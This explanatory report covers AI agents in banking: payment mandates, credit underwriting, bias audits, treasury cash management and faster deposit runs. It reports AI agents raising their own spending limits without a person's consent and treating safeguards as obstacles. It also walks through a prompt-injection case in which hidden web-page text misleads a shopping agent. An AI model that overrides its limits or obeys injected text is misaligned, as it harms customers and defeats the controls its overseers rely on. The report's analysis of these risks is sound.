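These designs are for buying goods and services, so a broker would need more than any of them offers. A mandate to trade options, for instance, would have to limit the largest possible loss as well as the price of each order. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, but somebody would have to write the loss limit and persuade brokers to enforce it.

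Most of these systems are young. Mastercard reports that Australia's first Agent Pay transactions included cinema tickets bought with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. In a live payment by ING, Worldline and Mastercard, the agent chose the product and started the payment, but the customer made the final decision, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *ING, Worldline and Mastercard Deliver Agentic Payment Milestone*. We can therefore learn little from that payment about purchases without human sign-off. Mitchell (2026), in *Visa adds Australian banks to AI payments programme*, describes how Visa's programme lets banks test agents' payments in a controlled environment. Payments through x402 have fallen considerably, and Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) raises the possibility that incentives had inflated the early numbers.

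A bank may have to support several of these systems at once, at least for a while. EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework for agents' card payments on 1 September. The draft concentrates on cases where the customer's permission has to last over time, which are also the cases where the bank's evidence of what the customer wants is oldest.

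### What a valid signature cannot show

A signature can be valid even when someone has misled the agent. Suppose hidden text on a web page convinces the shopping agent that the cheaper of the two shops has sold out. The agent buys the shoes from the other shop for $99, although the first still has them for $80. The shop it used is on the customer's list, the price is within her limit and every signature is valid.

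Mao and colleagues distinguish between a tool that gives an agent false data and one that alters a correct payment before it goes out. Signed mandates can catch an altered payment, because it no longer matches its signature, but not a wrong payment based on false data, because the agent itself signs it. Of the eight protocols and interfaces the researchers compare, six, including AP2 and x402, don't try to establish whether someone has compromised the agent's decision-making.

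AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and requires developers to treat every LLM and agent as a potential attacker. A mandate therefore protects the customer mainly by limiting what a misled agent can do. If she allows 50 purchases of up to $100 each, she can lose up to $5,000 without the agent breaking a limit.

Sellers can also deceive an agent by pretending to be someone else. The scam-detection service Ask Silver found fake sites posing as established British retailers among ChatGPT's recommended shopping results, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. The magazine adds that most major protocols help sellers trust buyers, and that helping buyers trust sellers has received far less attention. If the customer had allowed her agent to buy from any shop, it could have paid a fake one with a valid mandate.

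A narrower mandate reduces this risk but makes the agent less useful. The manufacturer could let its agent pay only accounts that the treasurer has already checked. Payment of a forged invoice with a new account number would then fail, but so would payment of a real invoice after the supplier changed banks, and the treasurer would have to handle the real one herself.

### The banks' warning of September 2026

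On 22 September 2026, six banks warned that shopping and payment agents could increase fraud, scams and disputes. They were NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ASB Bank, Capital One and Bank of America. Two of them, Commonwealth Bank and ING, had already taken part in the Mastercard payments described above.

Some of the banks' concerns are about how agents handle payment details. TimesLIVE's *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026) reports that agents may ask customers for card numbers and type them directly into websites, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent could favour products and payment methods that bring its provider higher commissions or lower computing costs. The banks also have a financial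 interest, since they would lose card fees if customers used some rival payment methods.

The banks also expect criminals to impersonate or compromise agents and merchants, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). In response, they propose that agents disclose their involvement and whom they act for, that customers control what they authorise, and that providers keep records of the customer's instructions, identity and intent. These records would help answer the four questions, at least after something has gone wrong. But the principles are voluntary and have no timetable, and the banks have left the details of how to implement them to a further paper.

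Customers also seem cautious. PYMNTS found that half of Americans had used AI to help them make a retail purchase, but only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

### Should banks keep agents out?

Some financial institutions already restrict third parties' automated access to customers' accounts. Retailers have begun to restrict shopping agents too. Centrum.cz's *Když AI nakoupí špatně, kdo vrátí peníze?* reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, partly because Muse did not identify itself sufficiently.

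The case for such restrictions is strongest when an agent uses the customer's password. The bank then can't answer any of the four questions, and the agent can usually do everything the customer can. If one provider stores the passwords of a million customers, a single break-in could expose them all. Customers who hand over their payment credentials may also be liable for transactions they did not intend, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group.

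American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table in debates over AI* argues that agents' ability to pay is developing faster than the means of identifying them, and compares this to the early years of online shopping. Companies then made it easy to accept card payments before they had good ways to verify buyers, and the resulting fraud cost billions.

However, a ban is hard to enforce, because an agent that announces itself is easy to block but one that works through the customer's browser may go unnoticed. Strict blocking therefore gives developers a reason to disguise their agents, which makes identification harder. In The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, 58% of UK merchants reported seeing agents' transactions on their platforms, even though standards for detecting them are limited. Some of those merchants may have mistaken other automated traffic for agents, and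 other merchants may have missed agents that were there.

Restrictions can also protect a company's own business. A bank that admits only its own agent makes it harder for customers to use another agent that might recommend a better savings account elsewhere. The six banks themselves list several threats to customers' choice, including limits on agents' access to platforms, compulsory wallets and higher charges for alternative providers. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) asks how authorities can prevent "walled gardens" as AI firms and payment systems each develop their own protocols. She also thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes.

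Banks have good reason to refuse agents that use customers' passwords, but banning all agents is harder to justify if a bank can offer them separate access. In the UK and the EU, customers can already let authorised companies see their accounts or start payments without sharing their passwords. A bank could extend this by giving each agent its own credential, which might at first allow it only to read balances and later to make small payments to known payees. If the agent misbehaved, the bank could cancel that credential while the customer kept using her account.

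## What changes when an agent decides who gets credit?

Lenders automated parts of the credit decision long before LLMs existed, so an AI agent usually takes over the work that people still did because it involved reading, judgement or explanation. The table divides underwriting into seven steps. Its entries describe typical arrangements, which vary by lender.

| Step | Before LLMs | What an agent can take over |
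|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | Web forms and automatic reminders; staff chased missing papers | Works out what is missing and writes to the applicant |
| Verify income | Direct links to payroll or bank data in simple cases; staff read the rest | Reads statements and accounts in any layout and compares them with the application |
| Score | Statistical models, mostly using credit records | Usually calls the existing model, but could judge the file itself |
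| Apply policy | Coded rules, such as a maximum loan relative to income | Interprets written policy that nobody has turned into code |
| Handle exceptions | A loan officer or committee | Weighs the applicant's explanation and decides whether to depart from policy |
| Price | A rate table or model, which some staff could adjust | Chooses or negotiates the rate and terms |
| Explain | Standard reasons and template letters | Writes the explanation and answers questions about it |

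Verification stayed manual because the documents are untidy. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that bank statements follow no standard format, so even adding up an applicant's unsecured loans takes both reading and arithmetic. The paper reports that mortgage lenders have recently begun to use agents for this work.

Scoring is more likely to stay with older models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) cites research finding that LLMs typically predict credit risk less well than established models from tables of figures, but can extract useful information from text. A bank could therefore have an agent read the bakery's accounts and pass the figures to a conventional model. But if the agent records a £20,000 loan from the baker's mother as sales, the model will score the business as stronger than it is. Testing the scoring model alone would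 not reveal the error.

### Why bad loans take months to show

Suppose a lender makes 5,000 loans a month, each for $10,000, and its agent's errors raise the share of borrowers who eventually default by two percentage points. That adds 100 defaults for each month of lending. If the lender loses 60% of a loan, or $6,000, when a borrower defaults, those defaults add $600,000 to its losses. If it notices the problem only after nine months, it faces $5.4 million in extra losses. Switching off the agent then keeps its errors from affecting later loans, but the lender can't call in the 45,000 loans it has already made.

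Even a lender with so much data can take nine months, partly because many lenders count a borrower as in default only after 90 days without payment. Someone who never pays doesn't appear in the default figures until about the fourth month.

Suppose a lender makes 5,000 loans a month, 5% of borrowers normally default, and the agent has raised this to 7%. If a tenth of all defaults show up within six months, the lender sees 35 defaults instead of 25 six months after the first month's lending. Chance alone would produce a number that high about once in 30 times, and a manager might blame the economy. By the end of the ninth month, three months' worth of loans have reached the same age, with 105 defaults instead of 75, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The lender could react sooner by watching for missed first payments, though many of those borrowers catch up.

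When an agent is too cautious about lending, the mistake is even harder to detect, because the default rate falls and the agent looks better. The lender can measure how much good business it lost only by lending to some of the people the agent would refuse.

### Machines against underwriters

The strongest evidence for taking people out of the decision comes from car loans. At the end of 2012, an American lender that buys loans from car dealers installed a system that could fully replace its underwriters, then randomly assigned each application to the system or a person with equal odds. *Human vs. Machine*, an unfinished draft by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), describes about 140,000 loans to subprime borrowers, who have poor credit records. The published version, *Rise of the Machines*, reports that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

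Both figures are relative. In the draft, 23.5% of the loans that people approved defaulted, compared with about 21.9% of those the machine approved, or about 16 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans. The draft measures "early" defaults, those in the first 24 to 36 months, so a car lender may wait years for a full comparison.

Applications were assigned at random, so the machine didn't receive easier applicants than the human underwriters did. But the researchers saw only the loans the lender won, not the applications it refused. Dealers offer each loan to several lenders, and the human underwriters charged 0.44 percentage points less interest on average than the machine, perhaps to win more loans. Some of the machine's extra profit therefore came from charging borrowers more. Higher interest rates don't explain why fewer of its borrowers defaulted, so the machine probably judged risk better too.

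People and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse on risky and complex loans, while the machine's results stayed relatively stable. A bank that lets an agent decide simple loans and sends difficult ones to a credit officer assumes, contrary to these results, that the officer will judge the difficult loans better than the agent would.

The underwriters' pay may have contributed to the gap between them and the machine. They earned commission, and the lender restricted risky loans above 125% of the car's value. The loans the underwriters approved clustered at that limit, where the machine's advantage was greater. The lender might have gained something just by changing how it paid its staff. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, also questioned the mechanisms behind the gap and how far the results apply elsewhere. The machine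 dates from 2012, long before LLM agents, so the experiment can't show how well an agent would lend.

### Where human discretion helps

A second experiment tested what happens when people can adjust a model's recommendations more easily. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 companies that sell goods on credit, as a steel supplier does when it gives a manufacturer 45 days to pay. All the companies used a scoring service whose neural network recommends a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a random half of them a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit.

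Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among the companies with the slider than among those without it. Total credit hardly changed, so the companies had moved credit from some customers to others. The improvement came mainly from private firms without social media accounts. For listed companies and private firms on social media, the model did about as well without the extra discretion.

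Giving suppliers discretion made late payment worse where several of them competed for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider also received more new orders, so they may have knowingly accepted riskier customers to win sales. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time, but suppliers also cared about what the customer would buy.

The companies without the slider could still depart from the recommendations, so the experiment did not compare people with a machine acting alone. The credit that companies in the study gave differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. The loans were also short and interest-free, and the test lasted only two months.

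An LLM agent might have narrowed the gap, because some of the suppliers' private knowledge was in written notes that an agent can read. These included a customer's assurance that it would eventually pay because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start. But once customers know that software reads their messages, they have a reason to write reassuring ones.

The results of the two experiments are compatible if people help mainly when they have information the model lacks and no incentive to bias the decision. Data from a Chinese small-business lender are consistent with this. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when decisions used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to express as numbers. The officers added less when they had conflicts of interest.

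The same lender has already tried removing human sign-off. According to the study's slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all the decisions until 2020, and AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought back loan officers to make the decisions after seeing the AI's recommendations. Their return doesn't prove that the AI failed, because the economy and the applicants also changed over those years.

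ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

Khoei notes that some car lenders automate much of their lending while others still rely mainly on people. Lenders may keep people partly because a model can fail when conditions differ sharply from its training data, as they did in the pandemic. A lender that has dismissed all its underwriters can't quickly replace them in a crisis.

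### Do LLMs treat applicants equally?

A fair test compares LLMs with existing lending. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential US data and found that applicants' observable risk explains most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of it.

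Early tests of LLMs found much larger gaps. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked LLMs for recommendations. The main model, GPT-4 Turbo, approved Black applicants with average credit scores 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. With low scores, the gap was 13.3 points. On average, Black applicants would have needed scores about 52 points higher to be approved at the same rate. The researchers saw similar patterns across eight models.

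In the main test, the researchers told the model each applicant's race, which a real lender could withhold. But gaps also appeared when they gave it only names or cities associated with one group. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, doubt that such instructions are enough, because they may hide the bias without removing it. They found racial gaps in open models available in July 2024, though not always in the same direction. In their simplest test, Mistral proposed higher interest rates for Black men with low credit scores but was also more confident about approving them. They reduced the gaps by a third on average by changing the models' internal calculations. They acknowledge that lenders do not normally let an LLM decide loans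 directly, so these tests show what could happen without other safeguards.

Newer models have done better. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using names to signal race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of comparisons. In lending, they could rule out a difference as large as 0.09 points on a five-point scale, but not a small bias when models ranked applicants against each other.

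Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference the study measured. This would matter to a lender that can fund only 50 loans and asks an agent to rank 80 applicants. The models also recognised obvious fairness tests almost every time, so a lender should disguise its tests. The study used only 12 loan profiles, with names as the only signal of race, so it can't show that Bowen and colleagues' findings no longer apply.

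A model can treat racial groups equally in its credit decisions and still retain information about race that could change those decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in their own names, gave an open model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The model treated both groups equally, but the names left a trace in its internal calculations. In some tests, the researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions by amplifying that trace.

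No ordinary lender would do that, and the paper is a preliminary draft. But the researchers also produced biased decisions by rewording the prompt and by retraining a tiny part of the model. A lender therefore needs to repeat its fairness tests whenever it or its vendor changes the prompt or the model.

Unequal treatment can also start before anyone decides on the loan. Toles and colleagues added deposits to bank statements, labelled each one only as a credit from a named person or company, and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of those with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. They flagged 92.4% of those with names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9% when the researchers wrote the same names in Latin letters.

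An applicant whose father has an Arabic name may wait longer for her mortgage if the lender asks for extra papers about foreign deposits, even if she eventually gets the loan. Comparing approval rates would not reveal the delay. The audit in *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) is designed to catch such differences. It ran 24,000 simulated credit cases through several agents, including a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower's advocate, and examined scoring and scrutiny as well as approval. In one condition of *AgentFairBench* (2026), the agent may ask for one more piece of information before deciding, so researchers can check whether it asks some groups more often.

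### One error, thousands of files

If a lender handles 5,000 loans in a month, a single agent can repeat the same misunderstanding across all of them. When 20 underwriters share the work, their habits differ and each person's mistakes affect only her own files.

Toles and colleagues tested this with 47 questions based on ones loan officers had asked a working assistant, such as which deposits count as large. They wrote several sets of documents for each question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing items. When asked to list transactions, it included at least one wrong item in 36.7% of cases but never left out a correct one. For example, it listed a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase.

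Gemini's errors also tended to recur. If it got a question wrong with one set of documents, it was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong with another set as it was after a correct answer. Running the agent twice and comparing the results would therefore miss many errors, because both runs may give the same wrong answer. But a consistent error is easier to fix. If a reviewer finds that the agent treats every wire transfer as international, one corrected instruction may prevent the mistake in thousands of later files.

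Adding agents doesn't necessarily improve credit decisions. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes tests in which up to fifty agents assessed 32 real credit applications. With fifty agents, the smaller of two models denied 30 of the 32, and the larger one referred 30 for further review. The larger model still scored a respectable-looking 0.83 on the study's outcome measure, so a bank that monitored only that score might not notice that its agents had stopped distinguishing between applicants.

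### When the law requires a person

None of the main laws in the EU, the UK or the United States requires a person to approve every loan before the lender pays it out, but some give applicants a right to human review afterwards.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to clarify that a lender can use the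 contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

A lender can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee give final approval. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that banks use to assess applicants. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to an agent's recommendation that loan officers almost always follow.

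From 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can do so even when a person makes the final decision.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Lenders can now automate most significant decisions without relying on the old exceptions, but applicants can still obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a quick click on "approve" may not count as meaningful involvement.

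Stricter UK rules still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. This could be a problem for an agent that reads whole bank statements, because payments to a clinic, a mosque or a union can reveal such information. A conventional scoring model that receives only income and debts avoids most of this problem.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. This would cover a loan to a bakery owner in her own name, but not one to her company. Lenders must assign trained people with the authority to oversee these systems and the ability to understand their limits, override their output and stop them. But the Act doesn't require these people to approve each loan, so a lender could comply by having staff monitor the agent and intervene when necessary. These duties were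 due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### When the law requires a reason

US law gives refused applicants a right to reasons, but no general right to a human decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, this "adverse action notice" must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must be specific, so writing that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The rule applies equally to decisions by people, scoring models and LLM agents.

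EU law also requires a useful explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

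LLMs write fluent explanations, but these may not help the applicant get a different answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. When asked to explain the decision, Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the housing authority would still refuse it because of the home.

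In tests of 20 LLMs, some cases had several reasons for refusal. For 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason in those cases, an applicant who changed everything the explanation mentioned would still be refused. The best models gave workable explanations in 92% to 99% of cases, and asking for every reason helped the weaker ones. The tests covered public benefits and access to computer systems, not credit.

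A US lender could run into the same problem while following the rules. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. An applicant refused on five separate grounds might therefore fix everything listed in the notice and still not get the loan.

Arunkumar V recommends generating explanations from the decision rules. A lender can do this with coded rules or many scoring models, because it can calculate what would have changed the result. If an LLM agent made the decision, the lender can change one fact at a time and rerun the agent, but it needs the version that made the original decision. In a test in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, one version of a system denied an application and a later version referred it for review. The researchers could reproduce and examine the denial only because they had stored evidence from the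 earlier version. A bank that rents its model may be unable to reproduce a decision once the vendor withdraws the version that made it.

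## What changes when agents manage cash and deposits?

AI agents could affect a bank's cash in two ways. The bank may let an agent decide when to send its own payments, and its customers may let their agents move savings to a rival that pays more interest. A bank that runs short of cash finds out the same day, when it can't make a payment, whereas a lender may not discover a bad loan for months.

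### A day on the treasury desk

Banks make their largest payments to one another through real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems, which central banks usually run. An RTGS system settles each payment separately and immediately, using money in the sending bank's account there. If the account holds too little, the bank has to borrow or wait for other banks to pay it.

A bank's treasury desk decides throughout the day which payments to send and which to hold back. With a large balance it could send everything at once, but that money usually earns less than the bank could make by lending it. With a small balance, some payments have to wait. Most customers can wait an hour or two, but a clearing house, which guarantees trades and collects collateral from both sides, may declare a bank in default for missing a deadline.

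Suppose a bank starts the day with £500 million. It owes a clearing house £300 million by 10 a.m., must send £400 million of customers' payments at some point that day, and expects £350 million from other banks around noon. If it sends the customers' payments first, it will have only £100 million for the clearing house. So it pays the clearing house first, which leaves £200 million for the rest of the morning.

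An agent managing a bank's cash has to decide how much to keep for emergencies. Suppose the bank has a probability p of unexpectedly needing £150 million before noon. The agent can hold back £150 million of customers' payments until then, which costs £1,000 in complaints and penalties, or it can send them and borrow £150 million at short notice if the need arises, which costs £15,000. Holding back is cheaper on average if p × £15,000 is more than £1,000, or p is above roughly 7%.

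An agent would have to estimate p, and it could use information that a formula can't, such as an email from another bank about a computer failure. A wrong estimate isn't necessarily expensive. If p is actually 20% and the agent estimates 2%, it sends the payments early, at an average cost of £3,000 instead of £1,000. It would be far more serious if the agent paid customers before the clearing house, and the bank couldn't take the money back because RTGS payments are final.

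An agent can also cause problems by being too cautious. If it always waits for incoming payments before sending its own, it may save its bank a little interest but hold up other banks. Suppose three banks hold £60 million each, and each owes the next £100 million, with the third owing the first. None can pay until it receives money, so no payments are made. If the first bank borrows £40 million, it can pay the second, which can then pay the third. The third can then pay the first, which can repay its loan. To prevent such delays, many payment systems require banks to send a share of their payments by certain times, or use software that settles offsetting payments together.

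### The BIS experiment

*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tested whether an LLM could make such choices. Aldasoro and Desai gave ChatGPT's reasoning model, which had no special training in payments, prompts describing simulated situations in which a bank faced a sudden shortage of liquidity or had several payments competing for the same money.

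The researchers tested whether the model would keep a reserve for emergencies, put payments in a sensible order when cash was tight, and balance speed against the amount of cash used. The bank in the example faced the same choices over its £500 million. The model's recommendations closely matched the main practices of prudent cash managers, preserving liquidity while keeping delays short. Aldasoro and Desai conclude from this that general-purpose LLMs could automate routine cash management, which might lower costs and let banks use their liquidity more efficiently. They also discuss what safeguards central banks and supervisors may need.

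Aldasoro and Desai are more cautious in the journal version of the paper. In the working paper they asked whether a model could "perform" these tasks, but in the journal they ask whether it can "assist with" them, and they call the scenarios "stylized". This wording suits the evidence better, because the model gave recommendations in a simulation and did not release any real payments.

A test prompt also gives the model the relevant facts in a few lines. In a bank, the agent would first have to collect balances, deadlines and expected receipts from several systems, and could misread them, as some of Nof1's trading models misread a list of prices. A bank also can't infer from good judgement in test scenarios how often the agent would fail in daily use. An agent that makes 500 decisions a day and gets 99.5% of them right still makes two or three mistakes a day.

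Advice that is good for one bank may also be bad for the group, as when the three banks each waited for the others. Payment Expert (2026) reports a similar concern in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper. The paper predicts that agents will choose routes for cross-border payments and manage liquidity and currencies in real time, but warns that agents relying on similar models and signals could act in unison. It describes adoption so far as experimental.

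Switching off a treasury agent can disrupt payments. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of this advisory group questioned whether kill switches could unintentionally disrupt critical functions. If the bank in the example switches off its agent at 2 p.m. with £200 million of payments still waiting, it must still have enough staff who know how to send them by hand before the payment system closes.

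### Where a company could start

Many corporate treasurers forecast their cash needs by hand and use an end-of-day sweep, which moves spare money from other accounts into a central one. Credit Strategy, a trade publication, expects agents to monitor balances in real time, predict shortages and start transfers between a company's accounts and currencies. This could reduce both borrowing and idle cash.

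Sweeps are one of the safer tasks to let an agent do without human sign-off. If an agent mistakenly moves £300,000 from the manufacturer's sales account to its payroll account, the treasurer can move it back because the company owns both accounts. The mistake costs little unless another payment fails in the meantime or the agent has converted the money into another currency. A sensible mandate would let the agent transfer money only between the company's own accounts.

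An agent could still leave the company short of cash by following its instructions. Suppose a large customer sometimes pays late, so the treasurer keeps £500,000 in an account that pays no interest. An agent told to minimise idle cash might use the money to repay a loan, leaving the company short the next time the customer paid late. To prevent this, the treasurer would have to tell the agent why the money was there, which she may never have written down.

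### Why banks value slow customers

Banks use deposits that customers can withdraw at any time to fund loans that last for years. This works because most customers leave their money where it is. A family with £20,000 in savings could earn an extra £400 a year at a bank that pays two percentage points more, but may never get round to opening an account there. A bank with £10 billion from such customers saves £200 million a year by not matching the higher rate.

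Liquidity rules also reflect this behaviour. An international standard, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. It assumes that 3% to 5% of the most stable insured household deposits will leave in that time, and uses 40% for many uninsured company deposits. These assumptions are based on how human customers behaved, so they could become out of date if many agents manage deposits.

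Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and £1 billion of its owners' money. It has lent £8 billion, invested £2 billion in government bonds and kept £1 billion in cash at the central bank. Customers with 15% of the deposits have told their agents to keep their savings in the best-paying insured account. A rival raises its rate at 9 p.m. on a Saturday, and within ten minutes the agents try to move £1.5 billion.

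The bank has only £1 billion in cash. It could sell the bonds or borrow against them, but hardly anyone trades bonds on a Saturday night. It could match the rival's rate, but that would cost £50 million a year if it had to pay half a percentage point more on all £10 billion. Nobody has panicked, and the bank's assets are still worth more than its debts.

Most banks would have some protection against rapid withdrawals. They often limit how much a customer can transfer in a day, and savings accounts with a notice period or a fixed term restrict when customers can take money out. In Britain, the Faster Payments system also caps how much more each bank can send than it receives before the banks settle with one another. The cap protects the other banks, but customers whose transfers fail may wonder whether their bank is in trouble.

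The money also stays in the banking system. The rival that gained the £1.5 billion could lend some of it back, and the central bank could lend too. A rush for better rates is therefore more dangerous for one bank than for banks as a whole, as long as lenders still trust the bank that lost the deposits.

### How fast people ran from Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 shows how quickly people can withdraw money even without AI agents. SVB was a Californian bank used by many technology start-ups. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits. SVB expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning.

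The table compares the run on SVB with the run on Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in 2008, and with a hypothetical run carried out by agents. The averages include every hour, day and night.

| Run | Money withdrawn | Time | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | About $17 billion | About 10 days | $1.2 million |
| SVB, 9 March 2023 | $42 billion | 1 day | $29 million |
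| Same amount through agents (imaginary) | $42 billion | 10 minutes | $4.2 billion |

*Bankansturm in Minuten*, an article from the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO, attributes much of the speed of the run on SVB to smartphone banking and social media. SVB's customers were also unusual. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit of $250,000, and many of its customers shared the same investors, some of whom advised them to leave. The ten largest accounts together held about $13 billion, so even a few agents working for large companies could start a serious outflow.

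Silicon Valley Bank owned plenty of bonds but couldn't turn enough of them into cash in time. It had pledged little collateral to the Federal Reserve in advance and couldn't move more there quickly. A bank that expects faster runs can pledge assets beforehand and practise borrowing against them. It can do this without knowing whether people or agents will make the withdrawals.

Human sign-off didn't prevent the run on Silicon Valley Bank, because the customers wanted to withdraw their money. It only limited how fast they could do so, since finance directors had to read a message, decide and log in.

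### When leaving costs almost nothing

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could speed up deposit runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). BTC-ECHO reports that he expects agents to notice warning signs or differences in interest rates immediately, and to move money faster than banks can manage their cash.

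Agents may also move deposits on weaker evidence than people would. Suppose a company has $1 million above the insurance limit and expects to lose 10% of it, or $100,000, if its bank fails. Moving the money makes sense if the probability of failure times $100,000 is more than the cost of moving. If the move costs the finance director $500 in time and disruption, she should move the money once the probability passes 0.5%. If an agent can do it for $5, it should do so once the probability passes 0.005%. If a rumour puts the risk at 0.1%, the expected loss is $100, which is less than the finance director's cost but 20 times the agent's.

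Whether a bank fails also depends on what other customers do. A very strong bank survives even if many customers leave, and a very weak one fails even if most stay, but a bank in between survives only if enough customers expect it to. Each withdrawal uses up cash and makes failure more likely for those who remain, so agents that withdraw early can give people a good reason to follow them. Investment funds face a similar problem, because investors who sell their shares early may get a better price than those who wait until the fund has had to sell assets cheaply.

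Agents built on the same model may reach the same conclusion about what others will do. This could help the bank if they all judge a rumour to be false. In Wang and Saxena's share-trading tests, however, two of the three models always sold after reading an unsourced report. But shares are a poor guide to insured deposits, which a customer's agent has little reason to withdraw out of fear. The customer could also tell her agent to ignore rumours, or to move money only if she would gain at least £100 a year.

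Barr wants stricter identity checks, clear limits on what an agent may do and approval for every transaction. Approval would restore some of the delay that agents remove, although customers who are already worried might approve a transfer within seconds. It would do more to slow a rush for better rates, because many customers would ignore a message offering them another £12 a year.

Limits help only if the agent can't change them. Researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine out of ten AI models they tested could raise their own spending limits without a person's consent on digital wallets from Circle, which issues digital dollars. Barr said that some models treated safeguards as obstacles to overcome. A bank would therefore do better to enforce a customer's daily limit on its own computers than to rely on the settings in the customer's agent.

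BTC-ECHO argues that agents already routinely move money in crypto, with more than 138 million transactions through the x402 protocol. But most of these were tiny payments, so they provide little evidence of how agents would handle a family's savings or a company's payroll.

The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent or made from a wallet that an agent controls, The Paypers reports. It also expects firms to understand the controls they need under stress. A bank that decides its policy on agents in advance can tell customers the terms when they connect one. If a bank starts refusing agents' withdrawals during a run, customers may take the refusal as proof that it has run out of money.

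### The Bank of England's assessment

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee finds that AI agents have become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control them, both individually and in groups. It expects these developments to make cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. These developments also tie financial firms more closely together through shared technologies and providers.

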